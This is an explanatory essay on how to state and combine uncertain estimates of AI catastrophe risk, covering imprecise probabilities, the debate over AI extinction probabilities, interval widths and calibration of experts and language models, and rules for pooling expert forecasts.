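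John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people can't assign a number to every probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. He also distinguished the amount of evidence from the direction in which it points. A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias might both be given a 50% chance of heads, but only the first figure has much evidence behind it. A set of probabilities can represent this difference by giving exactly 50% for the fair coin and 0–100% for the other.

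However, sets don't always shrink as evidence arrives. Suppose every committee member agrees that some new evidence is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The member at 1% moves to 9% and the member at 30% moves to 81%, so the range becomes much wider. A set that starts at 0–100% never changes, a problem known as belief inertia. Some philosophers reply that nobody should start from total ignorance, and others would discard members that had given the evidence a very low probability.

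A second problem is dilation, in which new evidence can make a precise probability imprecise. Suppose you know nothing about some claim. A friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, then paints over the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, your probability of heads is 50%. If the claim lands face up, the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, so your probability of heads becomes 0–100%. The same happens if the denial lands face up. The interval widens even though you have learned something, so its width is an unreliable measure of how little someone knows.

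The philosopher Adam Elga objects that imprecise probabilities permit bad decisions (*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, 2010). Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on the same toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but a person whose probability of heads is 0–100% has no clear reason to take either bet when it is offered, and may refuse both.

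Defenders of imprecise probability have answered Elga in different ways. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points to a decision rule that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged that such a rule exists. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's standards of rationality are too strong. They think a reasonable decision rule can permit refusing both bets, and that the rule Chandler favours gives strange results in other cases. Elga's argument therefore doesn't refute imprecise probability, but its defenders still disagree about how to make decisions with it. This disagreement gives regulators a practical reason to ask for a single number as well as an interval.

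*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) describes another model, by Gärdenfors and Sahlin, which keeps the set of probability distributions and adds a second-order judgment: a grade for how reliable each distribution is. The decision-maker considers only the sufficiently reliable distributions and chooses the option with the best worst case. This model is similar to the nested sets that researchers proposed for the IPCC, and it also requires someone to set the threshold for reliability.

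### Gregory Lewis's alternative to a range

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends that people keep their exact estimate and state its resilience separately. His example is an analyst who puts the chance of famine in South Sudan at 12% but isn't sure of the figure. Rounding it to 10% would put an error of a sixth into every later calculation, and writing "about 10%" or "fairly unlikely" wouldn't tell readers how unsure the analyst is.

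He suggests two ways of stating resilience. If people will eventually learn the true value, as with someone's height, the analyst can give an ordinary credible interval. If they won't, the analyst can predict what a better estimate would be, for example by saying "12%, but with five more hours' work I'd expect to move by 6 percentage points", or by giving a 95% interval of 0–45% for the figure that a group of superforecasters would reach. Somebody can check these predictions later by doing the five hours' work or asking the superforecasters, even if nobody can check the 12%.

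This is an advantage for one-off events, and it also exposes some careless statements. Suppose a researcher's estimate is 10%, and they expect further work to either double or halve that estimate. Halving must then be twice as likely as doubling, because the possible future estimates have to average 10%. If the two were equally likely, the average would be 12.5%, and the researcher should already have raised the estimate.

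Lewis also argues that rounding makes forecasts less accurate. In studies of geopolitical forecasting, even mediocre forecasters scored worse when researchers rounded their probabilities into seven bins. Typical forecasters lost only about 1% of their score, though, and rounding their probabilities to the nearest 10% made no detectable difference. He thinks the studies were too small to detect the harm from rounding to 10%. That is plausible, but a possible undetected effect gives AI forecasters little reason to defend a figure like 12% against 10%.

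A more serious difficulty is that an estimate can be resilient because its author is stubborn, or because nobody can find any useful evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this, noting that some highly speculative estimates, such as the probability of a war years from now, count as well founded by this measure because further study is unlikely to change them soon. A researcher who says "10%, and another month's work wouldn't change that" may therefore know almost nothing. A government can use resilience to decide whether to wait for a study, but it still needs a description of the evidence.

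### The case against AI extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the evidence is too thin for governments to use the probabilities at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a trusted theory, or a personal track record. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. It also lacks a theory like the physics that lets astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids using thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay in 2026 and judged newer estimates to be no more rigorous.

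Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that estimates of extinction risk from AI are unreliable is a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that evidence has little effect on these estimates and that selection may explain much of the worry, since people who think AI is powerful are more likely to study it.

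They also argue that a track record can't show which forecasters exaggerate rare risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one reports it exactly and the other never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, telling the two apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

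Those figures are so large partly because the scores mix rare events with common ones. An evaluator who looked only at 2,000 of the second forecaster's 1% predictions would expect about 20 events and see about 10, which would usually be enough to reveal the exaggeration. So evaluators can detect a general tendency to exaggerate rare risks, but they would need thousands of predictions about rare events, and a forecaster who did well on bank failures or epidemics might still be wrong about AI.

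Narayanan and Kapoor's deepest objection is that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that whoever proposes a restriction therefore has to explain the number behind it. They also doubt that policymakers understand the numbers. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented her own 15% estimate as a sign of optimism.

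Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" in September 2026 revived the complaint. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes such a figure from a senior researcher as an expert finding. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, is more sympathetic to the researchers but explains why people naturally misunderstand the figure. Most probabilities they meet, such as rain forecasts and surgical risks, come from an established procedure, so they assume this one does too. One remedy is to say that no good model exists before giving the number, though people who quote the number may drop the warning.

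### The defence of stated beliefs

In a reply called *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus argues that people who don't give a number still have a belief about the risk. Anyone who calls the risk "negligible" has estimated it too, in a word that other people will interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a threshold near 0.015%.

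Hickman thinks probability estimates help most when people say how new events would change them. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. A cyberattack that uses AI then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

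The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by the one-in-a-thousand risk after it, already gives one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate of one in a million. (Hickman calls the change from one in a million to one in a thousand a tenfold update, but it is a thousandfold one.) The inconsistency helps her case, because a reader can find and correct it only when the beliefs are in numbers. Even without any data on extinction, a reader can at least use the numbers to check whether someone's beliefs fit together.

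She also points to Metaculus's question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. News reports from those weeks contradicted one another, so a single figure that moved with the evidence was useful. But this is one success, on a question with frequent news and an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts, but they doubt that skill at making them carries over to forecasting extinction, and the Ukraine example doesn't show whether it does.

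### What each side would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as effects on jobs or military spending on AI, if the outcomes are unambiguous and the forecasters have done well on similar questions. They want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for this. They would ignore averages from surveys that only ask researchers for a number. They claim that nobody has the evidence for a usable extinction probability, but not that one is impossible in principle.

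Hickman would accept an extinction probability now, as long as its author states it clearly enough for others to compare and track. She would judge forecasters by their record on shorter-term AI questions and use their estimates mainly to identify warning signs and scenarios to avoid. Gregory Lewis would ask researchers for their best estimate and how much they expect it to change. An estimate of "10%, interval 1–30%" meets neither his standard nor Narayanan and Kapoor's unless the researcher explains what the interval means.

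The two sides are fairly close on forecasts of near-term events, and furthest apart on what a government should do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks which range they mean, and a reader of their essay asked whether the policies should also work if the risk is high. The answer affects how much a government can justify spending. If a policy would prevent the $100 billion catastrophe, an estimate of 10% would justify spending up to $10 billion on it. If the policy had to be worthwhile even at 1%, it could cost no more than $1 billion, unless it had other benefits.

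## How wide should a standard interval be?

Two researchers can agree on what their intervals describe and still choose different widths. Survey organisers often report the middle half of the answers, which is a 50% interval. The IPCC uses 66% and 90%, forecasters commonly use 80%, nuclear engineers use 90%, and statisticians usually use 95%. The table applies each width to the distribution that Developers A and B share, which has a median of 0.1%.

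| Interval | Half-width in standard deviations | Developers' distribution | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.030–0.34% | 11 |
| 66% | 0.95 | 0.018–0.56% | 31 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.010–1.0% | 100 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 0.005–1.9% | 370 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 0.003–3.4% | 1,140 |

All five rows represent the same belief, but the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end is about 100 times larger in the last row than in the first.

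### Converting one width to another

The half-widths in the table belong to a normal distribution, or bell curve. For a lognormal quantity they apply to the logarithm, so the conversion works on ratios. If an interval extends a factor f above and below its middle, then

new factor = f^(new half-width / old half-width)

For Developer A, this turns the factor of 10 at 80% into 10^(1.645 / 1.28), or about 19, at 90%, which gives B's interval.

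This works only if the distribution has the assumed shape. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, with a median of 10%. Converting that to a 90% range gives 0.1% to 253% with the lognormal rule, and –16% to 42% with a bell curve on the ordinary scale. Both ranges include impossible probabilities. Converting on the log-odds scale, which keeps every value between 0 and 100%, gives 0.08% to 80%, but it implies a median of 5.5% rather than the survey's 10%.

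A conversion can also go wrong without producing an impossible number. Suppose a third developer, C, reports the same median and 80% interval as A, but C's distribution has fatter tails. (On the logarithmic scale it is a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but gives far more probability to extreme values.)

| Measure | A (lognormal) | C (fat-tailed) |
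|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 0.030–0.34% | 0.037–0.27% |
| 80% interval | 0.01–1% | 0.01–1% |
| 90% interval | 0.005–1.9% | 0.003–3.5% |
| 95% interval | 0.003–3.4% | 0.0005–19% |
| Mean, counting values above 100% as 100% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

A regulator who used the lognormal rule to convert C's 80% interval to a 95% interval would put the upper end at 3.4%, but C believes it is 19%. C's mean is also nearly five times A's, although their published figures are identical.

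### How often people's intervals contain the truth

Converting intervals correctly doesn't help much if they were too narrow to begin with. Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, so it should be about 90% for 90% intervals. In experiments, people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, those intervals should have been 2.4 times as wide. On a logarithmic scale, a range from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate would have to run from 1/275 of the estimate to 275 times the estimate.

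Expertise doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. In one experiment, students at a Californian university and information technology (IT) professionals both estimated quantities about the university and about the IT industry. Each group's intervals were centred closer to the truth on its own subject, but they were also narrower. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

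The percentage people aim for seems to matter more. Budescu and Du found in 2007 that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right, and 50% intervals were too wide. This suggests that people have particular trouble with the tails of the distribution, which matter most for a catastrophe.

In a 2004 study by Soll and Klayman, cited by Hu and Simmons (2023), people were slightly less overconfident when asked separately for the lower and upper bounds than when asked for a range. Soll and Klayman suggested that people who consider each bound separately search their knowledge twice.

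*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a larger change. In the usual three-point format, the interviewer sets a confidence level in advance, and the expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. In the four-step format, which SaferAI later used, the expert gives the three values without a set confidence level, then says how likely the interval is to contain the true value.

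Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three small studies, two with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. Across all three, 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time. They describe this as much less overconfidence than earlier studies had found, although those studies involved other people and questions. The direct comparison between formats is better evidence. The four-step format did better by 0.61 standard deviations, but the interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be anything from negligible to large.

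Even with the better format, experts' 80% intervals missed the true value about 32% of the time instead of 20%. If their errors followed a bell curve, the intervals needed to be about 29% wider. A 90% interval happens to be about 28% wider than an 80% one, so an analyst who widened these experts' 80% intervals to 90% would have had ranges that contained the true value about 80% of the time.

### Intervals stated by language models

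Language models, which both Kauk and SaferAI used as a source of intervals, turn out to be overconfident as well.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search only articles from before then. No model's 90% intervals contained the correct answer 90% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved 79.1%, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, achieved 61.5%. In a smaller comparison of three models' 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the shortfall grew with the percentage requested, as it does with people.

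Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the latest systems may have better coverage than the ones tested. More reasoning also usually helped. Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% when it reasoned at high effort instead of low.

Asking older and smaller models for a higher percentage hardly changed their intervals' coverage. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used estimation puzzles from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's intervals had a coverage of 63% when it was asked for 90%, 59% when asked for 95%, and 64% when asked for 99%, so the stated percentage on such an interval is close to meaningless. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own distribution, without the tails, so asking for a higher percentage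 can't recover them.

*CausalDS*, a 2026 benchmark for AI data analysts, found that models' nominal 95% intervals for causal effects also contained the true value less than 95% of the time. It attributes 72% of the misses to intervals that were in about the right place but too narrow, and the rest to inaccurate estimates.

These results are relevant to SaferAI's models because its simulated experts were instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, that model's 90% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, since SaferAI asked about cyber attacks and its instructions told the model that it had been overconfident in the past. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges they were shown. Narrowing a skewed distribution lowers its mean. The researchers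 think this helps explain the odd result that two of the nine models showed less risk with the AI of the time than with no AI.

Analysts can correct their intervals with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They take a set of questions with known answers and measure how far each answer fell outside its interval. For 90% coverage, they find the distance that about 90% of the answers stayed within, then extend both ends of every new interval by that distance. When Epstein and colleagues tested this method on their puzzles, it brought coverage close to the target. It works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, so nobody can apply it with any confidence to the probability of an AI catastrophe.

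### Rescaling intervals with self-chosen confidence

Analysts who use the four-step format have to rescale the experts' intervals to a common width before comparing them. Suppose the expert in the earlier example, who is 70% sure that an attacker makes between 10 and 50 attempts a year, has a best guess of 20. Analysts could turn this into a 90% interval in several ways.

| Method | 90% interval |
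|---|---|
| Multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70 | 7–59 |
| Multiply those distances by the ratio of bell-curve half-widths, 1.59 | 4–68 |
| Fit a lognormal distribution to the two ends | 6–80 |

The first method is easy to explain, but it widens an interval too little if the underlying distribution is a bell curve. To convert a 50% interval to a 90% interval, it multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 1.8, when the correct factor is 2.4. It can also put the lower end of the interval below zero for a quantity that can't be negative.

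SaferAI fits a curve instead. It uses a beta distribution for probabilities and, for other quantities, a PERT distribution, which is a related curve with a fixed minimum and maximum. It puts the peak at the best guess, because people tend to report the value they find most likely. But a curve with a fixed maximum can't have a fat tail, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when the real distribution has one.

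All of these methods assume that experts judge their own confidence correctly. If someone who claims to be 70% sure is right only half the time, the rescaled interval will be too narrow whichever curve the analyst chooses. The methods usually also assume that the expert thinks the truth is as likely to be below the interval as above it, although the four questions don't ask about this. SaferAI let experts state any confidence from 50% to 100%, but a 100% interval on a bell curve is infinitely wide, so no multiplier can convert an expert's 100% interval to a 90% one.

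People can lose track of which percentiles an interval uses even when the analysts state them. To check their review process, SaferAI's researchers sent a cybersecurity expert a risk model with three deliberately altered estimates. Its columns gave a 5% bound, a mode and a 95% bound. The expert replied that the "5th/mode/90th" for one step were a little high, and suggested 40%, 60% and 80%. This may have been a slip, and it makes little difference here, because if 80% was meant as a 90th percentile, the 95th would be about 86% on a bell curve. The same slip matters more for a small risk with a wide distribution. Developer A's 90th percentile is 1%, and anyone who recorded it as the 95th would understate the true 95th percentile by roughly half.

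### Testing coverage

The best evidence that someone's intervals are wide enough is a record of past ones. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are sound and the questions are independent, the chance that five or more out of 20 miss the true value is only about 4%, so five misses are a good reason to suspect overconfidence. Having four or fewer misses is much weaker evidence that the intervals are sound.

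| True coverage of "90%" intervals | Chance of 5 or more misses in 20 | Chance of 16 or more misses in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% | 87% |
| 70% | 76% | More than 99% |
| 50% | 99% | More than 99% |

With 20 questions, the test would catch someone as overconfident as the typical participant in the older experiments, but it usually wouldn't catch a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time. Testing 80% intervals instead doesn't solve this. They produce more misses, but they do so for well-calibrated forecasters too, so the test has to allow more misses. If all of a forecaster's intervals are two-thirds of the right width, a threshold of five misses in 20 would detect the overconfidence in the 90% intervals 67% of the time. A threshold of eight misses, the nearest equivalent for 80% intervals, would detect it 56% of the time.

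The questions also have to be reasonably independent. If all 20 depend on how fast AI improves, misjudging that pace could produce a dozen misses, and a lucky guess about it could produce none.

Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster could give 18 absurdly wide intervals and two absurdly narrow ones, and score exactly 90%. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also use an interval score, which charges for width as well as for misses:

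score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the truth

Here α is the probability left outside the interval, 0.1 for a 90% interval, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the truth. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by reporting their real 5th and 95th percentiles. Qin and Andriushchenko measure width and distance on a logarithmic scale, so that questions with large numbers don't dominate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% interval of 10 to 1,000 cyber incidents and another gives 50 to 200. With logarithms to base 10, the widths are 2 and 0.6. If there are 100 incidents, both intervals contain the truth, so the scores equal the widths and the second forecaster does better. If there are 500, the first forecaster still scores 2, but the second scores 8.6.

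Nobody can run such a test on catastrophes, so it has to use questions about related quantities instead. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. They also point to data from security firms. One of their models predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise once AI systems can do every task in BountyBench, and the rise should be large enough to detect.

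Good coverage on such questions shows that an analyst can judge uncertainty about ordinary events, but it may not carry over to harder questions. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% on questions where the models searched for news once to 65% where they searched five times, probably because the questions with five searches were harder. Because coverage varied this much within one set of news questions, a good record on ransomware is only modest support for an interval around the risk of human extinction.

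SaferAI also ran a check that doesn't require knowing the true values. It tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation suggests that an expert doesn't widen their ranges much when they disagree with the group, but a high one doesn't show good coverage, because the whole group could be wrong.

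### Choosing a standard for AI figures

A 50% interval is a poor choice for a catastrophic risk because the mean can easily fall outside it. For a lognormal distribution, this happens once the error factor exceeds about 9, which is not unusual even for a nuclear component. An 80% interval contains the mean up to an error factor of about 68, and a 90% interval up to 224. SaferAI's charts plot the mean with the middle 50% of the distribution, and for the human experts' estimates of ransomware risk, the mean lies above that range.

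The case for 80% intervals is that people can judge the 10th and 90th percentiles better than more extreme ones, and that forecasters already use them. Well-calibrated 80% intervals are more useful than 90% intervals that contain the truth half the time. But 80% intervals can still be too narrow, as the 68.1% coverage in the four-step studies shows, and they leave a tenth of the probability above the upper end.

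Readers can compare a 90% interval directly with the IPCC's and Surry's, and it shows more of the upper tail than an 80% interval does. But its ends are harder to judge, so it needs a coverage record more. The ends of a 95% interval would be even harder to judge, and many readers would mistake it for a statistical confidence interval. If a developer has room for only one interval, 90% seems the best choice.

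Several percentiles would be better than any single interval. Developer C's risk has a median of 0.1%, a 75th percentile of 0.27% and a 95th percentile of 3.5%. A reader can tell that the tail is fat, because a lognormal distribution with the same median and 75th percentile would have a 95th percentile of only about 1.1%. The reader also knows that C's 90th percentile lies between 0.27% and 3.5%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

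The extra percentiles are informative only if someone actually judged them. When an expert has given just a range and a best guess, a 75th percentile calculated from a fitted curve mostly reflects the analyst's choice of curve, so the developer should say which figures came from the expert. Developers also should not count on extra percentiles to cure overconfidence. Hu and Simmons explain that asking people for a whole distribution is meant to make them consider more possibilities, but a person can spread probability over many values and still give the tails too little.

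Developers could reasonably publish the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, the mean, and how often the same experts' or models' intervals contained the true answer on related questions. If those intervals missed too often, developers should print the original interval beside any widened one, so that readers can see how much width the correction added.

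## How should several experts' estimates be combined?

If nine experts each give five percentiles, the analyst has 45 numbers, but most readers want a single distribution or probability, so the analyst has to choose a rule for combining the estimates. Experts on catastrophic risks often differ by factors of a hundred or more, and two reasonable rules can then give results more than ten times apart.

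### The main rules

In the formulas below, n is the number of experts and wᵢ is the weight of expert i. The weights add up to 1, so equal weights are each 1/n.

| Rule | Formula | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | f(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x) | Averages the probabilities that the experts give to each value |
| Logarithmic pool | f(x) = c × Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ | Takes the geometric average of those probabilities, then rescales by c so that they add up to 1 |
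| Quantile averaging | Q(u) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(u) | Averages the values that the experts give for each percentile u |
| Geometric mean of odds | p/(1 − p) = Π [pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]^(1/n) | Converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric average, and converts back |
| Median | The middle answer | Ranks the answers and picks the middle one |

Expert i's distribution is fᵢ(x), their value at percentile u is Qᵢ(u), and their probability for a yes-or-no event is pᵢ. With equal weights, the linear pool for such an event is the average of the experts' probabilities, and the logarithmic pool gives odds equal to the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

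### Combining five probabilities

Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The first row of the table gives the combined estimate under three rules, and the other rows show what happens if one expert changes their answer.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.001% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 1% |
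| Lowest answer falls to zero | 12.4% | 0% | 1% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 20.4% | 3.8% | 1% |

The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the 12.4 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. The mean of the other four estimates is 3%. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers in both directions, so a single estimate of zero can make the result zero. The median is the same in every row, which protects it from careless answers but also means that it doesn't reflect the views of a well-informed minority.

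The geometric mean of the experts' probabilities is 2.2% for a catastrophe and 84.9% for no catastrophe. These add up to only 87.1%, so the analyst has to rescale them to total 100%, which gives the 2.5% for a catastrophe in the table.

The right rule depends partly on why the experts disagree. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case where the arithmetic mean is exactly right. In this case, one expert has taken all the evidence into account, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is which. A government in that position would face an expected loss of $12.4 billion from a $100 billion catastrophe. If it used the geometric mean of odds, it would estimate the loss at $2.5 billion and spend too little on prevention.

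The arithmetic mean can also mislead when one person is badly wrong. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth, who has misunderstood the question, puts it at one in ten, the mean is about one in 100.

### Combining two distributions

Suppose two experts each give a lognormal distribution for an annual risk. Their medians are 0.00001 and 0.01, and both distributions have an error factor of 10.

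| Distribution | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.000027 |
| Expert 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| Linear pool | 0.0000017 | 0.00032 | 0.06 | 0.013 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.00003 | 0.00032 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| Quantile averaging | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.013 |

The linear pool's 90% interval covers most of both experts' ranges, and its upper end is about 36,000 times its lower end. For the logarithmic pool the ratio is 100, the same as for each expert, and the interval contains neither expert's median. The two pools have the same median, but the linear pool's mean is about 16 times higher, so a regulator who compares means with a limit of 0.001 would accept the system under the logarithmic pool and reject it under the linear pool.

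The logarithmic pool gives a 59% chance that the risk lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, although each expert, and therefore the linear pool, gives that range only 5%. A compromise like this makes sense for two noisy measurements of the same quantity, since the truth probably lies between them. But if the experts' errors were independent and as small as they claim, they would disagree this much only about once in 2,000 cases. At least one of them is therefore probably overconfident, and the logarithmic pool does not account for that.

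Quantile averaging gives the same mean as the linear pool but a much narrower interval. Averaging the logarithms of the values instead gives the same result as the logarithmic pool, but only because the experts' error factors are equal. If Expert 2 had an error factor of 100, averaging the logarithms would leave the combined median at 0.00032, but the logarithmic pool's median would fall to 0.00004. The logarithmic pool gives the narrower distribution more weight, which is a serious drawback if the narrowness comes from overconfidence.

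### What each rule keeps consistent

The linear pool has the advantage that probabilities still add up to 100% after pooling. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates this with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two events 25% each. By symmetry, each event should have a pooled probability of one-third, which is what the arithmetic mean gives. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, and the median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%.

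The gap can be larger for rare events. Suppose one expert gives a 9% risk of catastrophe from misuse of AI and 1% from loss of control, and another gives 1% and 9%. If the two causes can't both occur, both experts put the total at 10%. If an analyst pools the estimates for each cause separately, using the geometric mean of odds, the result is 3.1% for each cause, or 6.1% for the two together. Pooling the experts' totals by the same method gives 10%.

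A commenter on the post suggested rescaling the pooled probabilities so that they add up. The reply was that the pooled probability of one event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others. This is a problem for AI risk surveys, because one may ask about extinction as a whole while another splits it into several causes.

The advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same answer whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts put a risk at 1% and 30%, and then evidence arrives that both agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The analyst can multiply each expert's odds by ten and then pool them, or pool them first and multiply the pooled odds by ten, and the resulting probability is the same.

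| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 64.7% | 45.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 39.7% | 39.7% |

Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. It makes a group behave like one person with consistent beliefs, and an analyst doesn't have to worry about whether the experts saw the latest evidence before or after the survey.

Defenders of the linear pool reply that the evidence should also change how much the analyst trusts each expert. The expert at 30% had given the new evidence 3.4 times the probability that the expert at 1% had. If the analyst adjusts the weights by that factor, updating before pooling also gives 64.7%. This answers the objection in principle, but few survey organisers keep adjusting weights as news arrives, so in practice the linear pool's result usually depends on which step comes first.

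No rule of this kind can have both properties in general, so the choice depends on the task. Someone who must add up risks from several causes, as nuclear analysts do, has a strong reason to prefer the linear pool. The logarithmic pool is more attractive for a single forecast that people will update many times.

### Why pooling calibrated experts gives an underconfident result

A linear pool of experts' distributions is too wide even when every expert is perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved this for yes-or-no events, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to any numerical quantity.

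Averaging calibrated experts' distributions, known as linear pooling, produces intervals that are wider than they need to be, unless the experts always err together. Over many questions, the true values fall at percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 in a calibrated expert's distributions. The true value's percentile in the pool is the average of its percentiles in the experts' distributions, and this average varies less from question to question than a single expert's percentile does. The true value therefore falls near the middle of the pool too often.

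The effect is large when the experts' errors are unrelated. The table shows how often a pooled 90% interval would contain the true value when two experts give bell-curve distributions of equal width.

| Coverage of each expert's 90% intervals | Experts' errors | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Unrelated | 99% | 98% |
| 90% | Identical | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | Unrelated | 83% | 66% |
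| 50% | Identical | 50% | 50% |

The third row is closest to what researchers usually find in people's 90% intervals. In that row, the linear pool's extra width offsets much of the experts' overconfidence. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the linear pool has done so well in practice.

The last row shows a problem that could affect AI risk estimates. If all the experts rely on the same papers and make the same mistake, neither rule widens the interval, and adding more experts doesn't help. Language models trained on much the same text may be closer to the last row than to the third.

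*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of research on combining forecasts, describes a correction called the beta-transformed linear pool. The analyst forms a linear pool, then relabels its percentiles according to past results. In the first row, the truth would fall below the pool's 5th percentile only 0.5% of the time, so the analyst would relabel that point as roughly the 0.5th percentile. The correction can also widen a pool that is too narrow.

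Forecasters have used the beta transform less than the ordinary linear pool, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). Fitting the transform's parameters requires training data, which weather forecasters have in abundance but researchers estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe lack.

### Independent evidence and shared evidence

Sometimes the right combined probability lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. Suppose two experts both start by putting a risk at 0.1%. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 1%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence should put the risk at about 9%, because each piece multiplies the odds by about ten. The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds of the two experts' estimates are all 1%.

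But if both experts raised their estimates after reading the same paper, 1% is correct, and 9% would count the paper twice. Both experts answer 1% in either case, so the analyst has to find out what they know. Gneiting and Ranjan note that the ideal is to combine the experts' information instead of their probabilities. They quote earlier researchers who thought this would almost always be impossible, because there is too much data, companies keep it confidential, or experts can't identify the basis of their intuitions. Experts can at least share some of their information by talking between two rounds of estimates.

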